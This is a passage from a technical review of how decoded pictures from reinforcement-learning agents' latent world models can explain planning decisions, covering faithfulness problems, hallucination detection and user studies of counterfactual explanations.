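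If the ice fades, the user sees the car drive on normally and may conclude that ice makes no difference. Whether the pictures misrepresent the agent's decision depends on how the agent chooses its actions. DreamerV3's actor picks its first action from the edited state itself, so that action can reveal an effect that the later pictures no longer show. A planner would score routes using the same fading ice, so the pictures would accurately show the basis for its choice, even though they are wrong about the road.

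Berger and colleagues also found that imagined rollouts predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the environment. The bias did not appear when the model received new observations at every step. A foil's imagined return will therefore tend to look too good when compared with the real return of the agent's action. Imagining both rollouts avoids this problem only if the bias is equally large in each.

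### Training models to distinguish actions

As Kim's proposition implies, recordings alone may not teach a model what a different action would have led to. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, address this with a simulator whose full state they can save. They run the simulator once with an action $a$ and once with a reference action $a_\varnothing$, such as doing nothing. Both runs share the same starting state and random events, so the difference between the resulting latent states is the effect of the action:

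$$\Delta z = z^{a} - z^{a_\varnothing}$$

The model predicts the futures with and without the action, and an additional training term penalises the squared error in the difference between them. Suppose the correct values for a one-number latent state are 12 with the action and 10 without it, so the effect is 2. A model that predicts 15 and 13 is off by 3 both times but gets the effect right, whereas one that predicts 11 both times is off by 1 but misses the effect. Ordinary training favours the second model, but the added term penalises only the second.

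Resani and Shi tested their method against a control that trained on the same pairs of futures without comparing them. In one experiment, they fine-tuned LeWorldModel on 10,000 pairs from the task of pushing a T-shaped block. The error in predicted effects was 28.4 percent lower than the control's, and the error in ordinary predictions also fell. They measured both errors in each model's own latent space. They then translated the predicted effects into block movements on a new test set with unselected actions. In cases where the block moved, the predictions were no better than the control's. Training instead on natural sequences of expert actions reduced the error in the block's predicted movement by 13.5 percent on a matching test set.

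In another experiment, a simulated robot finger pushed a block whose mass and friction differed from those in training. Models trained from scratch with the new term had about 20 percent lower effect errors, but 51 to 53 percent higher ordinary prediction errors. Fine-tuning an existing model instead changed ordinary prediction errors by between −4 and +2 percent, and still reduced effect errors under the new physics by about 13 percent.

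Fine-tuning a planner's world model may make its rollouts more accurate, but if it happens after a decision, the rollouts used to explain that decision come from a model the planner didn't have at the time. The fine-tuning therefore has to happen before the agent makes the decisions to be explained. It also requires a simulator that can restart from an identical state. Because the training pairs differ only in the action, they don't directly train the model to handle edits to the situation, such as removing a lorry.

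*Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* describes a related error called counterfactual collapse. When two actions lead to futures that look alike but have different consequences, a model may give those futures nearly the same latent states. For example, if a robot tries to push a block hidden behind a screen, the camera image looks the same whether the push moves the block or misses it.

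The remedy is a training term that pulls rollouts with the same outcome together and pushes those with different outcomes apart. For rollout $i$, it is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\sum_{j\in P} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{j\in P\cup N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ measures how similar two rollouts are, $P$ contains the rollouts with the same outcome, and $N$ contains those with a different one. The constant $\tau$ is 0.07. Suppose a rollout has a similarity of 0.9 to one with the same outcome and 0.8 to one with a different outcome. The penalty is about 0.21. If the similarity to the different outcome drops to 0.5, the penalty falls to about 0.003.

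A planner using the resulting model succeeded in 74.6 percent of trials in a task with hidden objects, compared with 65.1 percent for the strongest of five alternatives. In a maze with corridors that look alike, success rose from 67.3 to 78.9 percent. Much of the gain disappeared when training left out pairs that looked similar but had different outcomes. In a kitchen task, the share of failures in which the planner chose a plan with a high predicted value but a low real one fell from 18.4 to 9.7 percent. An inaccurate rollout is the faithful explanation of such a failure, because the planner acted on that prediction.

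The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the new method used the simulator's hidden information about outcomes during training and the alternatives did not. No experiment gave an alternative the same information, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the new training term.

Two futures may look the same to the user even if the model represents them differently. If a hidden block moves in one future and stays still in the other, the two latent states can be far apart, but a perfectly correct decoder would produce the same image for both.

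## Do the decoded pictures show what the planner uses?

In most agents with a latent world model, the planner and the decoder both receive the latent state, but neither receives the other's output. The planner computes returns from the state, and the decoder computes an image. Even after a perfect edit and a perfect rollout, the picture can leave out something the planner relied on, or show something it ignored. The same applies to a policy such as DreamerV3's actor. (DIAMOND is an exception, because its generated frames are also the input to its next prediction.)

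### Two readers of one latent state

Suppose a planner prefers action $a$ to action $b$ when $Q_a(z)$ is higher than $Q_b(z)$, where $Q$ is the return it estimates from latent state $z$. The decoder turns the same state into a picture $D(z)$. For a small edit $\delta$, the picture and the preference change by approximately

$$\Delta D \approx J_D\,\delta, \qquad \Delta(Q_a - Q_b) \approx \nabla(Q_a - Q_b)\cdot\delta.$$

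The Jacobian $J_D$ measures how strongly each pixel responds to each number in the latent state, and the gradient $\nabla(Q_a - Q_b)$ measures how strongly the preference responds to each number. Training doesn't force the pixels and the preference to depend on the same numbers, so an edit to the latent state can change the picture without affecting the preference, or the other way round.

Edits to the latent state that leave a preference unchanged are very common. LeWorldModel's latent state has 192 numbers, and to first order the edits with no effect on a given preference form a 191-dimensional space. Edits that leave the picture exactly the same are much rarer, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values that could change. But an edit can also go unnoticed if it changes the picture only faintly.

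To see what this does to an explanation, suppose the cart at the fork has two copies of "door open" in its latent state. The reward predictor uses the first copy, $r$, and the decoder uses the second. During training, the encoder always set both copies from the same image, so they never disagreed and it made no difference which one a component used. The door route returns $10r - 3$ and the detour returns 4, so the preference for the door route is $10r - 7$. The researcher starts from a closed door, (0, 0), and can make four edits:

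| Edit | State after the edit | Picture | Preference for the door route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither copy | (0, 0) | Closed door | −7 | Detour |
| Both copies | (1, 1) | Open door | 3 | Through the door |
| Decoder's copy only | (0, 1) | Open door | −7 | Detour |
| Planner's copy only | (1, 0) | Closed door | 3 | Through the door |

After the third edit, the user sees an open door and a cart that still takes the detour, and wrongly concludes that the door didn't affect the choice. After the fourth, the user sees the cart head for a door that looks closed, and wrongly concludes that the cart is faulty. A researcher who adjusts an edit until the picture looks right could easily stop at the third row, because its picture is identical to the one in the second.

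A real latent state can likewise store related information in several places, like the car's speed and braking distance.

The mismatch can also occur without an edit. As Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mind the Gap*, LeWorldModel encodes an image of the goal and picks the actions whose last predicted latent state is closest to the encoded goal. All 192 numbers in the latent state count equally towards this distance, whether or not they affect the decoded picture. Suppose there were only two numbers and the goal were (0, 0). Plan A ends at (0, 3) and plan B at (2, 0), so the squared distances are 9 and 4 and the planner picks B. If the decoded picture depends only on the first number, A's final picture matches the goal and B's doesn't, so the user sees the planner reject the plan that looks better.

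### How the decoder came to be there

Decoders differ in how closely training connects them to the latent state. A jointly trained decoder like DreamerV3's shapes the latent state, but doesn't make the actor use the same information as the decoder. In the cart example, a latent state with two copies of "door open" would satisfy both the reconstruction term and the reward term.

A post-hoc decoder cannot influence the agent, which is an advantage when explaining an existing agent. However, the encoder was not trained to keep the details the decoder needs, so the decoder must leave any missing details vague or guess them.

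Other world models besides MuZero also lack a decoder. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) gives the examples of TD-MPC2, which learns by predicting values, and MuDreamer, a version of Dreamer without the reconstruction loss. A researcher could retrain such an agent with a decoder instead of adding one post hoc, but retraining produces a different agent, and its pictures may not apply to the original.

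### MuZero doesn't need to know what the screen looks like

A model that exists only to support decisions has to preserve only what those decisions require. This idea is called value equivalence. For a policy and a value function $v$, a model is value equivalent to the environment if both give the same expected result for a step:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[r + \gamma v(s')] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{environment}}[r + \gamma v(s')]$$

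Here $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next state. Suppose a button sends an agent to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, and both rooms are worth 5 points. A model that always predicts the red room still gives the button the right value. If a decoder turned that prediction into a picture, the user would see a red room every time and might think the agent pressed the button to get there.

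MuZero's standard training objective scores only its predicted policies, values and rewards, so it doesn't require the latent state to preserve the screen. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero jointly with a decoder on two board games and three Atari games, and trained versions without a decoder for comparison. In the table, strength means the average return for the Atari games and an Elo rating for the board games, with the version without a decoder fixed at 1,000. The last column describes pictures decoded straight from encoded observations, before the model had predicted anything.

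| Game | Strength with decoder | Strength without | Pictures before any prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go (9 × 9) | 1,089 | 1,000 | Accurate stones |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 | Some blurry, incorrect stones |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 | No ball |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 | No clear moving objects |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 | Blurry ball |

The pictures became less accurate as the model predicted further ahead. In Go and Gomoku, they stayed accurate for a few steps but were blurry after 20. In the Atari games, errors grew with depth, especially for small moving objects. MuZero had trained on predictions of only five steps. When Guei and colleagues compared whole games, the Atari pictures still followed the real game if the model had started predicting five steps earlier, but not if it had predicted everything from the first frame. In the board games, both kinds of prediction followed the real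 game well.

In Breakout, the player has to hit a ball with a paddle, and an agent could hardly score 359 without keeping track of the ball. The latent state therefore probably contains information about the ball that the decoder fails to draw. A user who looked only at the pictures might wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the ball.

Agents with better pictures didn't play better either. Guei and colleagues trained Breakout agents with different weights on the reconstruction loss. With weights of 1 and 15, most pictures were wrong, and the agents scored 384 and 382. With weights of 25 and 35, the pictures were much better, but both agents scored 359. They see no clear trend in the scores across all their settings, so the drop may be due to chance.

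The closest real example of the decoder and the value network disagreeing comes from MuZero's search tree for Gomoku. The search can continue past the end of a game or place a stone on an occupied point, because the model doesn't enforce the rules. The pictures decoded from such states were blurry. In one branch, Black had already won when White also completed a row of five, but the predicted value still correctly favoured Black. Across 500 games, values remained accurate for about ten steps past the end. So the value network can predict the right value from states that the decoder can't draw clearly.

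### What decoders show about LeWorldModel

In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that plans with a frozen LeWorldModel. The controller proposes a sequence of actions, uses the model to predict the result, and then refines the proposal three times. They added post-hoc decoders for two tasks so that people could see the predicted states. In TwoRooms, the agent has to pass through a doorway to reach a target, and PushT involves a T-shaped block.

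They measure image quality with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

$M$ is the range of possible pixel values and MSE is the mean squared error. The TwoRooms decoder reached 54.8 decibels on unseen episodes, or a typical error of about 0.2 percent of the range. Its squared error was 324 times smaller than a baseline that always shows the average image. For PushT, the error on fresh frames was only 3.7 times smaller than the baseline's. Bansal and colleagues consider this accurate enough to locate the block and the pusher, but not accurate enough to treat blur as evidence about the world model.

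To separate errors in the pictures from errors in the rollout, they display three rows:

- *Actual* frames come from the environment.
- *Re-encoded* frames are actual frames that have passed through the encoder and decoder, without any prediction.
- *Imagined* frames are decoded from the predicted latent states.

A difference between the first two rows cannot come from the dynamics model. If the re-encoded frames are accurate, a further difference in the third row suggests a prediction error. In one TwoRooms episode, the re-encoded frames closely matched the real ones throughout, but the imagined agent got stuck at the wall while the real one went through the doorway. The three rows show that the dynamics model made this error, which a user could not have determined from the imagined frames alone.

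Bansal and colleagues attribute any difference between the first two rows to the decoder, but the encoder could also have discarded the missing detail. If it did, the planner would lack that detail too, whereas it might still have the detail if the decoder was at fault. The three rows aren't enough to tell which happened.

There was also some agreement between the pictures and what the controller optimises. In a TwoRooms example, the predicted distance to the goal fell from 1.30 to 0.19 over three refinements, and the decoded final position moved visibly towards the goal. In a PushT example, the distance fell from 0.12 to 0.03, almost entirely in the first refinement. But the controller produced these plans itself, and an edit could change the latent state in a way that affects the distance without changing the picture.

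Caselli and colleagues tested LeWorldModel with an additional planner that chooses latent states as subgoals, and a second planner that works out the actions to reach them. Their post-hoc decoder reached 36.9 decibels from encoded frames and 33.1 from predicted states. They conclude that the latent states retain recognisable visual information, so the agent is unlikely to be failing because that information is completely lost.

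On PushT, the decoded subgoals were often diffuse, with no clear position for the block. The planner still gave them high scores because it scored a sequence by how close its end came to the goal. In a test with two subgoals, the search found a sequence that scored very well but began with a poor subgoal. The first subgoal had an error of 0.347, compared with 0.081 when the model used recorded actions, while the second had an error of only 0.011.

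Caselli and colleagues then kept the search close to action sequences from the training data. The pictures became sharper, and success at the longest distance rose from 15.3 to 32.7 percent. In this experiment, blur was a useful warning that the planner had moved into unfamiliar states. But the blur didn't affect the planner, which favored those states anyway. Sharpening the pictures without changing the search would have removed the warning and left the agent's behavior just as bad.

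### A decoder can correct the planner's mistakes

A decoder usually trains on latent states inferred from real observations, but an imagined rollout consists of predicted states, which can drift away from them. Shah and Shrestha address this mismatch with rollout-decoded reconstruction. During training, they let the model predict $K$ steps by itself, decode every predicted state $\hat z_{t+k}$ and compare the result with the real observation $u_{t+k}$:

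$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert D(\hat z_{t+k}) - u_{t+k}\rVert^2$$

They tested the method on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which produces chaotic waves. With the new method, forecasts stayed below the error threshold for 6.97 time units on average, compared with 3.87 for a model with the same number of parameters and ordinary training. Part of the gain came from better predictions, since the added term also trains the encoder and dynamics model. The decoder also improved. When both models' predicted states were at a normalised distance of 0.3 from the correct ones, the decoded error was 0.28 with the new method and 0.38 without it.

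That improves accuracy, but it can make an explanation less faithful. Suppose a robot's world model always predicts a block 2 centimetres too far to the left. A decoder trained on predicted states paired with real images can learn to compensate by drawing the block 2 centimetres further right. The picture then shows where the block will be, while the planner still uses the wrong position. The robot reaches too far left, and the user sees a rollout in which it seems to plan to miss.

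This also affects how to interpret Caselli and colleagues' decoder. They first trained it on encoded frames, then added a term that compared pictures decoded from predicted states with the real future frames. The decoder could therefore have learned to correct some of the model's errors, which would raise the 33.1 decibels it reached from predicted states. A decoder can correct only errors that follow a regular pattern, and Caselli and colleagues did not measure how much theirs corrected. Training the decoder only on encoded observations would be a safer way to show the predictions the planner uses, though pictures from predicted states would be blurrier.

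Shah and Shrestha's results with agents, which they describe as preliminary, don't show that better decoding improves decisions. On two simple control tasks, agents trained with and without the new term performed about equally well when the planner ran the world model the same way as during training.

### Which component made the error?

A wrong picture can still be a faithful explanation if the planner used the same wrong information. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, divide errors in a world model according to where they arise. They trained a model based on Dreamer 4, with 350 million parameters, on 200 simulated tasks and found three kinds of failure:

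- *Perceptual errors* occur before any prediction, when the encoder and decoder fail to reproduce the observation.
- *Ignored actions* occur in the dynamics model, which predicts much the same future whatever the agent does.
- *Diverging scenes* appear as the model predicts further ahead, such as a ball in Pong that jumps back into play after a point.

Their example of a perceptual error is a maze that the model has never seen. The reconstructed image shows the agent and goal in the right places, but with the walls of a different maze from the training data. It looks perfectly plausible. Whether it misrepresents the planner's information depends on which component replaced the walls:

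| Component that introduced the wrong walls | Walls in the planner's latent state | Does the picture match the planner's information? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Wrong | Yes |
| Dynamics model | Wrong in the predicted states | Yes |
| Decoder | Right | No |

Hansen and Wang treat the first and last rows as a single failure of the encoder and decoder together, because comparing the input and output images can't separate them. A researcher could probe the latent state for the real layout. Even without a probe, if the imagined agent stops where the real maze has a wall but the picture shows open floor, the latent state probably still contains the wall.

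In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) look for errors directly in the latent state and use a decoder only to inspect the results. They note that a predicted state can look statistically ordinary and still decode to a scene that never occurs. To build their detector, they take pairs of consecutive latent states from real recordings, add noise to the second and train a network to predict the direction back to the original. The network then estimates how far, and in which direction, a predicted state would have to move to plausibly follow the previous one.

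The detector was tested on two navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze, with a frozen world model. Given a wrong prediction and a correct one, it scored the wrong one higher with a probability of 0.80 on Wall and 0.69 on PointMaze (chance is 0.5). Because the latent state has a separate vector for each image patch, the detector can also show where in the image a prediction goes wrong. In long rollouts, the fifth of the patches with the highest scores contained more than 80 percent of the total error.

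If a picture contains a strange object and the detector flags the same patch, the dynamics model is the more likely source. If the detector doesn't flag the patch, the decoder becomes a more likely source than it was before. But detection rates like these are too low to identify the source in a single case. The method also misses wrong predictions that are still possible successors of the previous state.

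If a latent edit removes a lorry, the detector will flag the jump from the original state to the edited one as impossible. The researcher should therefore start from the edited state and check the transitions after it. Alrasheed and colleagues also used the detector to correct predictions, which reduced errors by 6.4 percent on Wall and 3.0 percent on PointMaze. But a rollout corrected only for display is no longer the one the planner used.

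### Details the latent state doesn't contain

A decoder can also add details that the latent state never contained. A decoder that minimises squared error learns to draw the average of all the training images that fit a given latent state:

$$D(z) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid z]$$

Suppose the latent state doesn't record whether a door is open, but the door was open in 90 percent of the training images that match that state. The decoder will draw an open door with a faint trace of a closed one. A decoder designed to produce sharp images might draw a completely open door, with no sign of uncertainty. The planner had no information about whether the door was open, so this cannot have affected its choice, but the user clearly sees an open door in the picture. A language model that describes latent plans could likewise add details that are typical of such a scene.

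The unseen maze looks like a case of this, but the wrong walls may have come from the encoder instead. A more direct test would use pairs of real scenes that differ in one detail but receive the same latent state. If the decoder draws that detail anyway, the detail must come from the decoder's training.

Altmeyer and colleagues raise a related problem for classifiers in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2024). Many methods make counterfactuals look realistic with a separate model that has learned what the data usually look like. The realism then comes from that model, and the explanation may no longer describe the classifier. Altmeyer and colleagues propose counterfactuals that are only as plausible as the classifier permits. A decoder can have the same effect as the separate model. For example, Yeh and colleagues' search includes a step that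 makes the decoded scene more likely, which helps a person recognise the scene but doesn't show that the agent represents it that way.

### What a good reconstruction proves

Joint training ties DreamerV3's pictures to its latent state, which is a good reason to trust them more than pictures from a decoder added to MuZero afterwards. If the decoder accurately reproduces varied, unseen frames, the latent state must contain much of what distinguishes them, but the actor may still ignore most of it. Joint training also covers only the combinations of latent values that the encoder produces. An edit can create others, such as one in which two copies of "door open" disagree.

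Researchers can also check a decoder on real frames, as Bansal and colleagues did. This is worth doing for every decoder, since a bad result is a clear warning. But a decoder can score well on average and still make the error that matters. Suppose it leaves out the one object that matters to the player, a white ball of 4 by 4 pixels on a black background, and gets the rest of a 224 by 224 image exactly right. Its PSNR is still about 35 decibels, which is higher than the average Caselli and colleagues' decoder reached from predicted states. Researchers should therefore report the score separately for the objects a user is likely to ask about.

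A good score on familiar frames also may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Hansen and Wang's encoder and decoder averaged 38.3 decibels on ten tasks from their training set, but 17.3 on ten new tasks. The score on the new tasks rose to 38.0 after further training that included data from them. An edited state has no real frame to compare with, so the researcher has to judge how far the score from ordinary states applies.

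Another of Hansen and Wang's measures needs no real frame. They decode a predicted state, encode the resulting image and measure how far the new latent state is from the original:

$$u = \lVert \hat z - \mathrm{Encode}(D(\hat z))\rVert$$

They adjusted this measure for the amount of movement in a scene, and the adjusted version had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with rollout quality. They used it to predict errors in ordinary rollouts, but it could also test edits. In the cart example, the state (0, 1) decodes to an open door, which the encoder turns into (1, 1), so $u$ is 1. The state (1, 0) decodes to a closed door, which the encoder turns into (0, 0), so $u$ is again 1. The two consistent states return unchanged, so the test would catch both misleading edits without flagging either of these.

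The check would also raise some false alarms. An edit to a car's speed may be lost when the state is decoded and re-encoded, because a single image doesn't show speed. The check can also miss details the decoder invents. If every door in the training images was red, the decoder may draw a red door from a latent state that contains no information about colour. The encoder then discards the colour and returns exactly the same state, so $u$ is zero.

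## Do these explanations help people understand the agent?

A picture that shows exactly what the planner used doesn't help a user who can't understand it. Researchers usually test whether people learn from an explanation by giving them a task, such as working out why an agent failed, and comparing those who see the explanation with those who don't. Singh and colleagues did this with pictures from a world model. Other studies used single altered frames from video games, or videos from a simulator.

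### A world model that runs backwards

Singh and colleagues call their backward-running model, which shows what the situation should have been for the agent to do what the user wanted, a reverse world model. It predicts an earlier state from a later state and the action in between. It learns alongside the ordinary world model and from the same recordings, but without the rewards and episode endings, and with two further changes:

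- They play each recording backwards.
- They shift the actions by one step, so that each image comes with the action that led to it and not the one that followed.

Suppose a recording contains a closed door, the action "open" and then an open door. If they only reversed the order, the model would receive the open door together with whatever the agent did next. After the shift, it receives the open door and "open", and learns to predict the closed door. In the notation for DreamerV3, it computes

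$$h_{t-1} = f(h_t, z_t, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat z_{t-1} \sim p(\hat z_{t-1} \mid h_{t-1}),$$

so $h$ now summarises what happened afterwards instead of what happened before. A decoder turns the predicted state into a picture.

Such a model learns which states usually came before a given action and its result. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an earlier state $s$, given the action $a$ and the next state $s'$, is

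$$p(s \mid s', a) \;\propto\; p(s' \mid s, a)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;\rho(s).$$

Here $\rho(s)$ is how common the state was in the recordings, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is how often the agent took the action there, and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is how often the action then led to $s'$. The user wants to know about $\pi$, but $\rho$ can produce the same picture. Take the robot whose behaviour may depend on the colour of a pallet, and suppose the camera can't see the pallet once the robot has lifted it:

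- *The colour matters.* Half of the pallets are blue and half are red. The robot lifts 90 percent of the blue ones and 10 percent of the red ones.
- *The colour doesn't matter.* The robot lifts every pallet, but 90 percent of them are blue.

In both cases, the reverse model gives a 0.9 probability that a lifted pallet was blue. The user sees a blue pallet and concludes that the robot avoids red ones, which is true only in the first case.

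### Why did the robot fail to make coffee?

Singh and colleagues tested their explanations online with 70 people who were not AI experts. They randomly assigned 37 to see the explanations and 33 to a control group. Participants watched a simulated robot try to make coffee in a modified version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The recipes used odd ingredients, such as lava or milk straight from a cow, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense.

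In each of four scenarios, the researchers had tampered with one object, and participants had to find out what had gone wrong. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, one from the moment the robot left its best route and three from random moments. The explanation group also saw, next to each snapshot, a generated picture of what the robot would have needed to see to take the right action. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

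| What the researchers did | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27.03% | 3.03% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86.49% | 33.33% |
| Obstructed an object it needed | 62.16% | 27.27% |
| Removed an object it needed | 83.78% | 42.42% |
| All scenarios | 64.86% | 26.52% |

In the hardest scenario, one of the 33 people in the control group answered correctly, fewer than the about two expected from guessing. Nearly three quarters of the participants who saw the explanation still answered incorrectly.

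The explanation group was also more satisfied (p ≈ 0.004), reported a lower mental workload (p ≈ 0.0001) and trusted the agent more (p ≈ 0.034). The extra pictures improved accuracy without slowing people down. The explanation group averaged 3.55 minutes per scenario and the control group 3.68, which is not a significant difference.

The overall test of accuracy treats each person's four answers as independent, which gives 148 answers in one group and 132 in the other. But someone who is good at spotting changes will probably do well in several scenarios, so the test overstates the evidence. This doesn't affect the main conclusion, because the difference is also significant in each of the four scenarios alone, where each person gave only one answer. The result for trust is weaker, and a common correction for testing four hypotheses would require a p-value below 0.0125.

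### Was it the agent's reasons that people learned?

It is less clear why the pictures helped. Singh and colleagues overfitted the agents by training each one in a single layout, so that a small change would make it fail. The reverse model learned from the same recordings, which included no other layout, so it could draw the normal kitchen whether or not the agent relied on the missing object. A picture of the normal kitchen next to a snapshot of the altered one makes the change easy to spot. An ordinary screenshot of the untouched kitchen might have helped just as much, but no group saw one.

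The participants' answers were still correct, because the researchers had changed only one thing and knew it caused the failure. A user at home doesn't have that guarantee. If the cow, the stove and the table had all moved, the reverse model might put all three back, and the user couldn't tell which had caused the failure. If the robot had been trained in many different kitchens, there would be no single normal layout for the model to restore.

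Singh and colleagues also don't report whether the agent would have taken the desired action in the generated state. This matters because they hope users will rearrange the environment to get the behaviour they want, though they did not test this. Gajcin and Dusparic warn that a counterfactual that doesn't lead to the promised outcome can waste the user's effort and erode their trust. For example, someone might repaint all their pallets for a robot that ignores colour.

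Higher trust isn't necessarily a good result, since participants had just watched the agent fail four times. No group saw misleading pictures, such as ones that restored the wrong object, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice them or trust the agent just as much.

### Earlier studies with a single altered frame

Two earlier studies showed people what a game screen would have to look like for an agent to act differently. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson and colleagues worked with an agent that plays Space Invaders. Their generator redraws a frame from two inputs: a short summary of the frame, from which training has removed clues about the agent's action, and the agent's action probabilities. To make a counterfactual, they search a compressed version of the agent's latent space for a nearby point where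 the agent would choose another action. They then give the generator the original summary and the action probabilities from that point.

In the first test, 30 people rated how real 30 images looked on a scale from 1 to 6. Real frames scored 4.97 on average, the counterfactuals 4.00, and images from a simplified version of the generator 1.93. The difference between real and counterfactual frames was not statistically significant, but in such a small study this doesn't mean they looked equally real.

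Another 60 people had to tell a normal agent from a flawed one that couldn't see its own ship. The two agents had similar scores. Participants played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent and guessed which one was flawed. They then looked at ten explanations for each agent, noted which objects the agent seemed to pay attention to, saw a chart of their own answers and guessed again. Half of the participants saw the generated frames. The other half saw real frames, chosen from 25 million recorded ones as the most similar in which the agent had acted differently.

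| | Generated frames | Most similar real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flawed agent before the explanations | 57% | 63% |
| Found it afterwards | 90% | 47% |
| Identified the specific flaw afterwards | 60% | 17% |

Many of the real frames differed from the original in so many ways that participants couldn't tell which differences mattered. The generated frames differed less from the original. In the frames generated for the flawed agent, the ship never moved, which was a strong hint that the agent couldn't see it. But Olson and colleagues used a stronger generator setting for the flawed agent to make the changes easier to see, so some of the difference between the two agents' frames may come from that setting rather than from the agents.

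Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) set a harder task in *GANterfactual-RL*. They group frames by the action the agent chooses and train a network to translate frames from one group into another, as image generators turn horses into zebras. The network needs only recorded frames and actions, not access to the agent's internals. It is trained to produce realistic frames that a second network assigns to the desired action, and to recover the original frame when it translates back.

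Participants in the study saw three Pacman agents. One played for the normal score, one pursued only power pills, and one was rewarded for staying alive. For each agent, participants saw five game situations and had to name the object that mattered most to its strategy. The control group averaged 0.8 points out of 3, the group with the older method averaged 1.18, and the group with the new method averaged 1.65, which was significantly higher than both other groups.

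Huber and colleagues analyzed data from 81 people, and the way they excluded others may have favored their method. They removed anyone who never looked at the counterfactual frames, a rule that could not exclude anyone from the control group. They kept all 30 recruits in the control group but only 23 in the group with the new method, and some of the seven excluded may have been the least careful.

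Better understanding did not help people choose an agent for a purpose. When participants were asked which agent would score more points or survive longer, the three groups did about equally well. Answering requires knowing the game as well as the agent. The cautious agent survived about nine times as long as the one that played for points, but earned less than half its score. People with explanations weren't more satisfied either. The control group rated their satisfaction 3.77 out of 5 on average, significantly higher than the 3.20 from the group with the older method. Some participants complained about visual errors in the generated frames.

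### Useful pictures can be unfaithful

An explanation is useful if people do better at a task with it than without it. It can be useful without being faithful, and vice versa. A complete list of a policy's weights and activations would be faithful but useless to almost everyone. A plan of the normal kitchen would probably have been useful in the coffee study, even though it contains no information about the agent.

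Huber and colleagues provide evidence that this gap occurs in practice. They fed generated frames back to the agents and counted how often the agent chose the action that the frame was supposed to produce:

| Agent | Olson and colleagues' method | Huber and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Pacman, normal score | 28% | 59% |
| Pacman, power pills | 20% | 49% |
| Pacman, survival | 20% | 46% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% |
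| Space Invaders, flawed | 17% | 53% |

The Space Invaders agents have six possible actions, so an action picked at random would match the target 17 percent of the time. The older method matched it only slightly more often, so most of its frames were probably wrong about what the agent would do. Even so, 90 percent of Olson and colleagues' participants found the flawed agent with the help of these frames.

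This was possible because the task didn't require the individual claims to be true, only that participants notice that one object never changed across ten pictures. The pictures contained real information about which objects the agent ignored, but were unreliable about which change would alter its action. A user therefore couldn't rely on them to learn whether a particular alien made the agent move left.

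The low rates have two likely causes. First, the older generator is never trained to produce frames that change the agent's choice. Olson and colleagues find a point in the latent space where the agent would act differently, but a separate network generates the frame and may not preserve that change. Second, the test may lower the rates. The agents normally receive four consecutive frames, but Huber and colleagues gave them four copies of the generated frame, which removes all motion.

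Some tasks depend more on what the agent actually does. In *RACCER* (2023), participants study ten states with explanations and predict the agent's action in ten new states without help. Olson and colleagues decided against a similar test because earlier research had found that people with explanations sometimes predicted actions worse than chance. Even good predictions wouldn't prove that people had learned the agent's reasons, because they might only have noticed a pattern in its behaviour.

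### From one frame to a rollout

None of these studies tested a forward rollout. Olson and colleagues and Huber and colleagues showed one altered frame at a time, and the reverse world model's pictures each show a single earlier state. As of 2026, no user study seems to have shown people a learned world model's rollout of what follows an edit or a different action.

Success with single frames may not carry over to rollouts. To compare two frames, users have to find what differs between them, and Olson and colleagues made this easier by highlighting the changed pixels. Two rollouts can start with one difference and end with hundreds, most of them consequences of the first, so highlighting them all would no longer direct the user to the cause. Prediction errors would add further differences. But a rollout can show motion and consequences, which a single frame can't.

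The closest evidence comes from Amitai and colleagues, who tested their simulator videos of a car taking its second-best action. Three agents received different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and participants judged which of these each agent prioritized. Some participants saw the videos, some saw a bar chart that split the agent's estimated return into the three kinds of reward, and some saw both. In one study, 115 people each saw one of these three explanations, and in another, 49 people each saw all three.

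| What people saw | Correct, 115 people | Correct, 49 people |
|---|---|---|
| Car's behaviour only | 31% | Not tested |
| Counterfactual videos | 42% | 40% |
| Bar charts | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and bar charts | 64% | 63% |

Combining the two explanations worked significantly better than using either alone, which supports showing a planner's value estimates next to its imagined rollout. Videos alone may have been of little use. Amitai and colleagues report that the videos beat guessing, but their example question has only two answers, and guessing on such questions would be right half the time.

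People also didn't prefer the explanation that helped them most. In the smaller study, 57 percent ranked the videos first and 53 percent ranked the combination last, so a developer who relied on users' preferences would have picked the videos.

The choice of situation matters too. When Amitai and colleagues selected moments where the agent's estimated returns differed most between actions, the car usually corrected the forced action immediately, so the two videos looked almost the same. Longer videos would give the paths more time to separate, but later events would have more influence on what people saw.

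In *ACTER* (2024), explanations that compared action sequences did not help non-experts diagnose or correct an agent's failures. Participants first studied explanations of which earlier action the agent could have changed to avoid a crash. They then had to find the action to change, and a better alternative, in ten new crashes. One possible reason the explanations didn't help is that counterfactuals alone aren't enough to explain an agent in such a complex scenario.

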